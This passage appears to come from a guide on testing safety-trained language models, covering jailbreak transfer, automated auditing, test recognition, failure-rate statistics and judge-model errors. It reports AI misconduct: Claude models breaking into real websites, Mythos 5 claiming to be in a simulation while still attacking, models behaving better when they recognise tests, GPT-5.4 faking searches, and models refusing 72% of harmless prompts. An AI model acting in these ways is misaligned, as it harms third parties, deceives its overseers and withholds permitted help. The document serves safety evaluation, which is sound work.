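where u₀ is the unsafe rate in that category before safety training, u₁ the rate after training on the other eleven categories, and u₂ the rate after training on all twelve. Suppose the unsafe rate on fraud starts at 60% and falls to 12% without fraud examples and 8% with them. Transfer is then 48/52, or 0.92, so the other categories taught the model nearly everything it needed. If the figures for malware are 60%, 45% and 10%, transfer is only 0.30. Malware needs its own examples, and the team should worry about related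 subjects that it never listed.

Twelve such runs and one on the full dataset take 13 hours on one GPU. Running everything three times, to see how much the results vary by chance, takes 39 GPU-hours, or about five hours on eight GPUs. With the original WildJailbreak recipe, which needs 289 chip-hours per run, a single round of 13 runs would take almost twenty days on eight chips. A small dataset is much easier to investigate than a large one because retraining on it is quick, and this may be worth more to a careful team than the compute it saves.

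A test that removes one category, such as fraud, from the training data can mislead in two ways. Some fraud examples may remain under another heading, such as economic harm, and make transfer look better than it is. Removing the category also shrinks the dataset, so one extra run should leave out the same number of examples at random. If that run does just as badly on fraud, the missing fraud examples weren't the cause.

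In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a harder version of this test, training on one kind of jailbreak and testing on two others. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token through only a few of them. The researchers retrained the experts that successful jailbreaks activated most, then adjusted the router. The table shows how often a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model responded safely to each kind of attack.

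| Trained on | Scrambled text | Nested stories | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 4% | 4% | 9% |
| Scrambled text | 100% | 50% | 18% |
| Nested stories | 2% | 100% | 19% |
| Persuasion | 0% | 6% | 100% |
| All three | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Liang and colleagues report that protection spread to attacks the models had not been trained on, but their figures support this only weakly. Twelve of their tests, across this model and a smaller one, used an unfamiliar attack. Safety improved in six of them and got worse in the other six, and only two of the improvements exceeded ten percentage points. The perfect scores in the last row are therefore weak evidence of how the model would handle a fourth kind of attack.

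A model can also appear to transfer well to new attacks because it has started refusing harmless requests too. When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights of the smaller model on scrambled text alone, it resisted every nested story and 98% of persuasion attempts, but it also refused 72% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, up from 17%. Its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 62% to 19%. Each run therefore needs harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

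### Training on a quarter, half and all of the data

The next step is to train on 25%, 50% and 100% of the examples and plot the share of safe answers separately for each test slice. The smaller sets should keep the same mix of topics, and all the models should train for the same number of steps, or the smallest set may look worse because its model trained for less time. The two partial runs add about two GPU-hours. Plotting the model without any safety training also helps, because if it already answered safely on a slice, that slice can't show whether the data made a difference.

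If a curve is still rising at 100%, more examples of the same kind will probably help. If it is flat near the top, the model has learned what it can about that slice from these examples, and the team can work on something else. If it is flat near the bottom, the examples either don't cover the slice or have poor responses, and adding more of them probably won't help.

Kumar and colleagues' experiments contain examples of all three. They trained on half, three quarters and all of two datasets. One was their own cleaned set, with about 8,600 training pairs in this experiment, and the other had about 36,000 pairs built from BeaverTails. The table shows the average share of safe answers on three benchmarks unlike the training data, and how often the model gave a higher probability to the safe answer in a held-out pair than to the unsafe one.

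| Model and dataset | Measure | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, cleaned set | Safe answers on new benchmarks | 54.0% | 83.9% | 96.0% |
| | Held-out pairs ranked correctly | 84.4% | 87.3% | 89.6% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, cleaned set | Safe answers on new benchmarks | 87.7% | 89.7% | 88.6% |
| | Held-out pairs ranked correctly | 87.8% | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, BeaverTails | Safe answers on new benchmarks | 75.6% | 79.2% | 76.8% |
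| | Held-out pairs ranked correctly | 61.0% | 61.4% | 62.1% |

Qwen needed all of the cleaned set. With half of it, the model answered almost half of the harmful requests in the new benchmarks, yet it still ranked 84% of the held-out pairs correctly. A team watching only the ranking figure might have decided that half the data was nearly enough. Each result comes from a single run, but the 42-point gain is far larger than the variation of about four points observed between repeated runs of this method.

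With BeaverTails, Qwen's curve flattened out at around 77%, well below the top, even though the set was more than four times as large. Kumar and colleagues suspect its pairs were still noisy after filtering. Doubling the set again would probably help less than replacing the bad pairs.

LLaMA's average is flat too, but the average alone would not have shown the team how much results differed between tests. The model gave safe answers to the blunt requests in AdvBench about 95% of the time at every size. On SorryBench, a broader test of refusals, it stayed between 80% and 84%. Performance on AdvBench looks nearly saturated, while improving on SorryBench probably requires different examples.

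Liang and colleagues found that 25% to 50% of their jailbreak examples usually worked about as well as all of them, though results for persuasion attacks fluctuated somewhat. Their advice to use less data is reasonable for the attacks in the training set. But the Qwen model trained on persuasion examples resisted none of the scrambled requests, and there is little reason to expect more persuasion examples to change that.

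### Letting another model search for failures

All of these tests contain only situations that someone thought to include. An automated auditor can search more widely. Petri, the tool that Chen and colleagues used to check their automated researchers' methods, builds each scenario from a seed, a short description of a situation to explore. The auditor model plays the user and makes up the results of the tested model's tool calls. The documentation for the current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, also describes rollbacks, in which the auditor returns to an earlier point in the conversation and tries something else.

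In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors each tried 181 seeds on every model, and three judge models scored the results, giving 362 conversations and 1,086 scores per model. These scores can be used to compare models' behaviour, but not to estimate how often a model will misbehave in use. The measured rate depends on how many of the seeds invite misbehaviour, which Anthropic calls "largely arbitrary".

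An auditor is useful partly because it can adapt. Liang and colleagues trained the smallest of their three models on a fixed collection of conversations in which people had led models step by step towards a harmful answer. The trained model responded safely to 68% of such conversations. When a team of attacking agents changed tactics in response to the model's answers, even a version trained for the purpose responded safely only 45% to 55% of the time.

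A small team can write seeds for the empty cells of its coverage map, but those are gaps it already knows about. It should also collect ideas from real incidents and from people who didn't help write the data. Anthropic recommends trying new seeds on older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily, to see whether the seeds can provoke any misbehavior. The team can instead use its own model from before safety training. If the auditor finds nothing wrong with that model, the seeds are too weak for a clean result on the safety-trained model to mean much. The team should also hold back some seeds until the end, because it will probably write new training examples in response to what the others reveal.

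Audits can miss unsafe behavior in ways that look like progress. When Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, several models took fewer drastic actions that nobody had requested. After reading the transcripts, the researchers found that this was likely because some models had overlooked the opportunities to act, which now came later in the conversation, surrounded by routine material. A team should therefore check whether the model noticed the opportunity in each run, and calculate the failure rate only from the runs in which it did.

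Other failures occur in places that no audit covered. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 assessment of its own models, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Claude models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs and broke into real websites in three incidents. Anthropic did not notice until it reviewed its old logs after trouble at OpenAI. Reading a sample of logs from every kind of test, including capability tests unrelated to safety, is tedious but might have caught this earlier.

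### Whether the model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would in use. If it recognises a share *a* of the test scenarios and never misbehaves in those, then

rate when it doesn't recognise the test = measured rate / (1 − a)

If the measured rate were 1% and the model recognised 30% of the scenarios, the true rate would be 1.4%, which is little cause for concern. If it recognised 95% of them, the true rate would be 20%.

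This assumes that the recognised scenarios are otherwise like the rest, which is doubtful. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial digest of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, notes that clear recognition appeared mainly in situations such as the most extreme scenarios. A model is presumably also most likely to do something terrible in those scenarios, so the formula may understate the problem.

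The share *a* is also hard to measure. Counting how often a model remarks that it may be in a test is easy but unreliable. Mythos Preview made about 30% more such remarks than Claude Opus 4.6, but according to the digest, Anthropic attributes this mostly to the model refusing more often and wording its refusals differently. In the system card for the later Mythos 5, Anthropic describes rates of test recognition as "significant, and not always verbalized".

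What a model writes about its situation can also be wrong, and recognising a test, or claiming to, doesn't always make a model more careful. During one of the incidents on the real internet, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic found that the environment contained clear evidence that it wasn't, and that the model's actions were consistent with knowing this. When the researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked.

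Changing the test and observing how the model's behaviour changes is more informative. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research, 2025) reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and that adding awareness reduced it. Suppressing awareness inside a model takes specialist tools, but any team can write two versions of a scenario, one with the usual signs of a test and one that closely imitates real use, and compare how often the model behaves unsafely in each.

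To make Petri's tests more realistic, Anthropic rewrote the seeds with more concrete detail and added a second model that checked each of the auditor's messages and sent back implausible ones. On Claude models, the two changes together cut signs of test recognition by a median of 47.3%. Petri 3.0 has an add-on called Dish, which Anthropic says can run tests with a model's real system prompt and the software used around it. A team about to release a product already has both and should test with them.

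Anthropic's August 2026 risk report argues that test recognition only partly undermines its assessments. Mowshowitz doubts this, and adds that recognition would undermine them far more if a model were dangerously misaligned. He has a point, because Anthropic can only measure how much recognition changes the behaviour of the models it has. Those are mostly well-behaved, and a dangerously misaligned model would have much more reason to act differently when tested. Such strategic behaviour seems unlikely in a small model trained on a thousand refusals. A more ordinary problem is that the model may have learned to refuse little besides requests that look like benchmark prompts, which the two versions of a scenario would also reveal.

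### What a clean result leaves open

A model that passes every test may still misbehave in response to a cue that no tester tried. Qureshi gives the example of a mention of the sea, which nobody would think to put on a coverage map. Anthropic's risk report has a category for misalignment that appears under conditions too narrow for testing to catch reliably. The company is less confident that it has kept this risk low than it is for misalignment that appears across many situations.

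The tests also cannot rule out a model that waits for the right moment to misbehave. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, acknowledges that its own audits might not catch a sophisticated model that sabotages its developers' work only when confident of success. Each result applies only to the model as it was when tested, and may no longer hold after the model is fine-tuned further or given a new tool, or after someone invents a new jailbreak.

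More testing makes some of these failures less likely to go unnoticed but cannot rule them out. Where a single failure would be very serious, the team needs a safeguard that still works when the model's training fails, such as a filter, a limit on what the model can do with its tools, or human approval for irreversible actions.

### Matching the remedy to the warning sign

Only some bad results call for adding more examples, though that is the most obvious response. In the table, the figures for the first two signs, for blanket refusal and for adaptive attacks come from experiments by Kumar, Liang and their colleagues, and the rest are invented. After any repair, the team should repeat the tests of both harmful and harmless requests, and should leave enough time before release to do so.

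| Warning sign | What it might look like | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A slice is still improving at full size | 54%, 84% and 96% safe answers with 50%, 75% and 100% of the data | More examples of the same kind |
| A slice has levelled off too low | 76%, 79% and 77% safe answers | Better responses if many are faulty, otherwise different examples |
| A category depends on its own examples | 45% unsafe without them, 10% with them | More examples from that category, and different ones from related subjects |
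| The model has learned one form of request | 2% unsafe on held-out questions, 20% on instructions | Different examples, with the same requests in new forms |
| A whole column of the map is empty | None of 2,400 examples includes tools | Different examples, starting with existing requests in a setting with tools |
| Protection spreads by blanket refusal | Resists every unfamiliar nested story but refuses 72% of harmless prompts | Better responses, plus harmless requests that sound harmful |
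| The model resists fixed attacks but not adaptive ones | 68% safe in fixed conversations, about 50% against attacking agents | Another safeguard, such as a filter that reads the whole conversation |
| Behaviour changes when the test looks real | 1% unsafe in an obvious test, 8% in a realistic one | Different examples that resemble real use, and limits on tools until the gap closes |
| A failure is rare but very serious | One dangerous action in 400 audited conversations | Another safeguard, even if new examples seem to fix it |

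## How many tests are enough, and how far to trust the grader

A model that passes all 100 tests in a slice may still fail on 3% of such requests in use. If its true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes all *n* of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

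p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After *n* independent tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n, because a model with a higher rate would pass every test less than one time in twenty.

The table applies the rule to a service that receives a million requests a day of the kind tested.

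| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that the result can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

The true number of failures may be far lower, or zero. But showing that there is at most one a day would take three million tests without a single failure.

The value of a clean result therefore depends on how rare the failure is. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench. If a model passes all of them, the odds that its failure rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of about 14. The odds that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall by less than a quarter, and a model that fails 0.1% of the time would pass the whole test 59% of the time.

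### Twenty-four slices

Suppose a team uses its coverage map to choose 24 slices and writes 100 prompts for each. The model fails on 12 of the 2,400 prompts, all in the same slice.

The overall failure rate is 12/2,400, or 0.5%, with a 95% upper bound of about 0.8%. A team that required less than 1% overall would release the model. But all 12 failures are in the bad slice, where the rate is 12%, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 20%. If failures were spread at random over the 24 slices, all 12 would almost never fall in the same one.

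The other 23 slices each passed all 100 of their tests, but any one of them could still have a failure rate of 3%. Pooling their 2,300 tests gives an upper bound of 0.13%, but only on the average failure rate across those slices.

To bound a slice at 1%, the team needs enough clean tests that a model failing 1% of the time would pass them all with a probability of only 5%:

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 299

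That is about 300 prompts per slice, or roughly 7,200 in total. But each of the 24 bounds has a 5% chance of error. If every slice had a true failure rate of 1%, the chance that at least one would pass anyway is 71% (1 − 0.95²⁴).

For all 24 bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, the team can divide the 5% equally between them, which leaves each slice about 0.21%:

n = ln(0.05/24) / ln 0.99 ≈ 615

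This comes to 14,760 prompts. The calculation holds even if failures in different slices are related, because the chance that at least one bound is wrong can't exceed the sum of each bound's chance of being wrong. Adding slices raises the number of prompts per slice only slowly, to 684 with 48 slices.

Requiring a perfect score can also reject a good model. A model that fails on 0.1% of requests in every slice would pass all 615 tests in a given slice 54% of the time, but would pass all 24 slices less than one time in a million. The team could allow up to three failures per slice and still claim a 1% bound, but it would need about 1,200 prompts per slice. The team has to choose the rule before seeing any results, and it needs new prompts to retest a slice it has repaired.

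### Related prompts and unrepresentative tests

Test prompts are rarely independent, because many are variations on a few templates. Kaur gives a standard correction for groups of *m* related prompts whose results have a correlation of ρ:

effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If 300 prompts come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they give about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to 1.9%. This is only an approximation, but it shows why paraphrasing the same prompts is a poor way to reach 615.

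The tests must also resemble real use, because a model that passes them all may still fail often on kinds of request they left out. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful requests with 9,089 messages from real users. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. But those messages were ordinary conversations, so the benchmarks may resemble real misuse more closely.

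A developer that already has a model in use can draw its tests from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this for its GPT-5 models. The researchers took conversations with the previous model, removed the last answer and had the new model write its own. They used the share of bad answers to forecast the share after release, then checked the forecast once the model was released.

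The forecasts were off by an average factor of about 1.75. The worst one for GPT-5.4 predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers, the model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast was too low mainly because the simulation didn't reproduce the real system closely enough. It was about as accurate overall to assume that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. But the simulation was closer for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

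### People who search for weaknesses

The rule of three applies to users whose requests resemble a random sample from the test. An attacker instead tries something, reads the answer and adjusts the next attempt. If one prompt in 100,000 gets past a model's training, a 3,000-prompt test will probably include none of these, but someone who finds one can reuse it and share it with others.

Attackers can also repeat a request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 plainly harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it always chose its most probable next token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request at an ordinary level of randomness, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

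One answer per prompt is enough to estimate an average rate if the test uses the same settings as the real service, but it is a poor way to find out which prompts are dangerous. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the verdict on a single answer differed from the majority verdict on 20 answers from the same model for about 7.5% of prompts.

Kaur recommends counting an entire adaptive attack as one test, however many messages it takes. Counting each query as a test is one reason the vulnerability rates of Anthropic's filters were hard to compare.

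Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) show in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* how much repeated attempts at a task can change what a clean test result means. In their example, a dangerous task has four stages, and an agent fails all ten tests started at each stage. The testers want to show, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task. The 40 failures support this claim for up to 169 attempts at individual stages if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

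### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Some researchers try to predict failures that a test is too small to contain. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that even a prompt the model refuses has some probability, *p*, of getting a harmful answer. They convert each probability to a score:

score = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that the score of the most dangerous prompt rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts:

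highest score among *n* prompts ≈ c + d × log n

The researchers fit the constants *c* and *d* to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line. The table shows an invented example in which each tenfold increase in prompts reduces −log p by a third.

| Number of prompts | Chance of a harmful answer to the most dangerous one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
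| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A developer who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 test prompts would almost certainly have seen no failures and no sign of this trend.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Overall, 72% of their forecasts for the most dangerous prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value. Of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were that close. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were large.

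Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether any prompt would have a success rate above 50%. The method also assumes that future requests come from the same source as the test prompts and that users don't adapt. Jones and colleagues tested it on at most a thousand times as many requests as they had measured, so a forecast from 1,000 prompts to a billion would go far beyond the evidence.

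Angell and colleagues made it cheaper to measure the probabilities that such forecasts need. They changed a model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampled answers from this unsafe version, and corrected for the change:

estimated *p* = average of [h × P(answer from original model) / P(answer from unsafe version)]

Here *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a safe one. If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer one time in ten and the original gives it one time in 100,000, each time that answer appears, it counts as 0.0001 of a failure. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing, and about 500 were enough to measure a probability of around one in 10,000, but it requires access to the model's weights.

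The measurements also showed that rewording a prompt can greatly change its result. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 model was about one in a million. After an innocent rewording with the same meaning, it was 19%. Angell and colleagues forecast the worst result among new prompts quite accurately, but this was an easy test because most of these prompts were rewordings of requests they had already measured.

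*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare, extreme behaviour using only a model's answers. The method finds prompts that produce somewhat extreme behaviour, searches near them for more extreme cases, and multiplies the probabilities of the steps. It produced estimates with as few as 200 queries, but these were for excessively long or repetitive answers to artificial prompts. Eshra and colleagues warn against treating the estimates as rates in real use.

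### The judge model as a measuring instrument

All these calculations assume that someone can tell a safe answer from an unsafe one. A judge model usually does this, and it makes two kinds of mistake. It misses some unsafe answers and raises false alarms about some safe ones. If it detects a share *s* of unsafe answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of safe ones, then

observed rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

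true rate = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which medical researchers have used since the 1970s. Take a judge that detects 80% of unsafe answers, wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, and flags 2% of all answers. The true rate is

(0.02 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) ≈ 1.3%

In 10,000 answers, about 127 are unsafe, and the judge catches 101 of them. It also flags 99 of the 9,873 safe answers. About half of its 200 flags are therefore false alarms, even though it correctly labels 99% of safe answers.

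When failures are rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on *f*. If people check 2,000 safe answers and find that the judge wrongly flagged 20, the estimate for *f* is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.6% to 1.5%. The true unsafe rate could then be from 0.6% to 1.8%, even if the other two numbers were exact. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty, and a way to decide how many safe and unsafe answers people should check. When failures are this rare, most of the answers they check should be safe ones.

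If the grader flags only a few answers, it is simpler for people to read them all. Menezes and colleagues did this for their Brazilian model, Manacá. An automatic check had counted 6 of 218 answers as failures to refuse, but only one of the six was a real safety failure.

Reviewing the flagged responses doesn't recover the failures the judge missed, and the possibility of missed failures makes a clean result weaker evidence. If the judge detects a share s of failures, the rule of three becomes 3/(s × n) for n tests. With 80% detection, 300 tests without a flag give an upper bound of 1.25% on the failure rate instead of 1%, and the 615 prompts per slice in the earlier example become 769. If the judge can't recognise a kind of harm at all, a clean result gives no bound on how often it occurs.

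A judge's error rates can also depend on which model wrote the answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against using one set of error rates for several models without justification. A team comparing its model before and after safety training should therefore check the judge on answers from both versions, because the training may have changed how the model words a refusal. The paper also warns that corrected results become unstable when the judge is weak, because s − f is then close to zero.

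### A judge that refused to grade

A judge can also fail by giving no grade. Menezes and colleagues used a Claude model to score Manacá and other models on a Portuguese version of MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability. The test's safety category had only six prompts, and the judge refused to score any answer to two of them.

Nothing crashed, because Anthropic's system returns such a refusal as a successful reply with "refusal" as the reason for stopping. The scoring program averaged the grades it had, and the reports didn't show that the average covered only four of the six prompts.

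The team noticed the refusals while grading the models for their final comparison. They then searched every earlier report for the same pattern and found it in all eight of the project's MT-Bench result files. The averages were correct for the graded prompts, so the team left the data unchanged and revised the reports, which now show the number of graded answers beside each score and count the judge's refusals separately.

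The missing grades did little damage here because the team's main safety result came from the separate test with 218 prompts. But a judge is probably most likely to refuse to grade when a request is especially dangerous, so the missing grades may come from the prompts that matter most. A cautious team can count every ungraded answer as a failure until a person has read it. In a slice of 300 prompts with ten missing grades, the failure rate on the test could be as high as 3.3% even if the other 290 answers were safe.

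### What a release decision could state

The team with 24 slices could record its decision in a table like this one, whose results are invented. All the bounds hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, and they allow for a judge that detects 80% of failures. People have read every flagged or ungraded answer.

| Slice | Prompts | Confirmed failures | Upper bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, in English | 769 | 0 | 1.0% | Release |
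| Self-harm, several turns | 769 | 3 | 2.0% | Repair, then test with new prompts |
| Fraud, in Spanish | 100 | 0 | 7.5% | Test more before release |
| Chemical weapons | 769 | 0 | 1.0% | Add a filter, because 1% is too high for this harm |
| Conversations of over 40 messages | 0 | – | None | List as untested and limit conversation length |

Testing becomes impractical for the chemical weapons row. The team would need about 300,000 independent prompts for that slice alone to bound its failure rate at one in 100,000, even with a perfect judge. Kaur suggests that developers in this position state openly that a test with no failures can't establish safety, and name the other evidence they rely on.

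Most developers publish much less than this. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about leading models and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful answers and tests. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported rate of 0% may not mean zero failures if the developer doesn't give the number of tests or explain how it rounded.

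The decision should also specify what the team will monitor after release and what result would make it act. For the slice on fraud in English, the team could grade 1,000 real conversations a week. If the true failure rate were 1%, it would see 16 or more failures in less than one week in twenty, so it could investigate when it sees that many. The untested slices need monitoring most, since the team knows least about them. Jones and colleagues also suggest tracking the highest probability of a harmful answer among real requests, which could give a warning before any harmful answer appears.

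Monitoring can also cover problems that nobody has named. After releasing GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 answers for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They allowed for up to ten unknown kinds by dividing the 5% chance of error among them, as in the example with 24 slices. This ruled out any new kind that occurred in more than about 0.003% of answers, provided that their search would detect any kind that occurred at least ten times. At a million answers a day, a new kind of failure could still occur up to 29 times a day within that limit.
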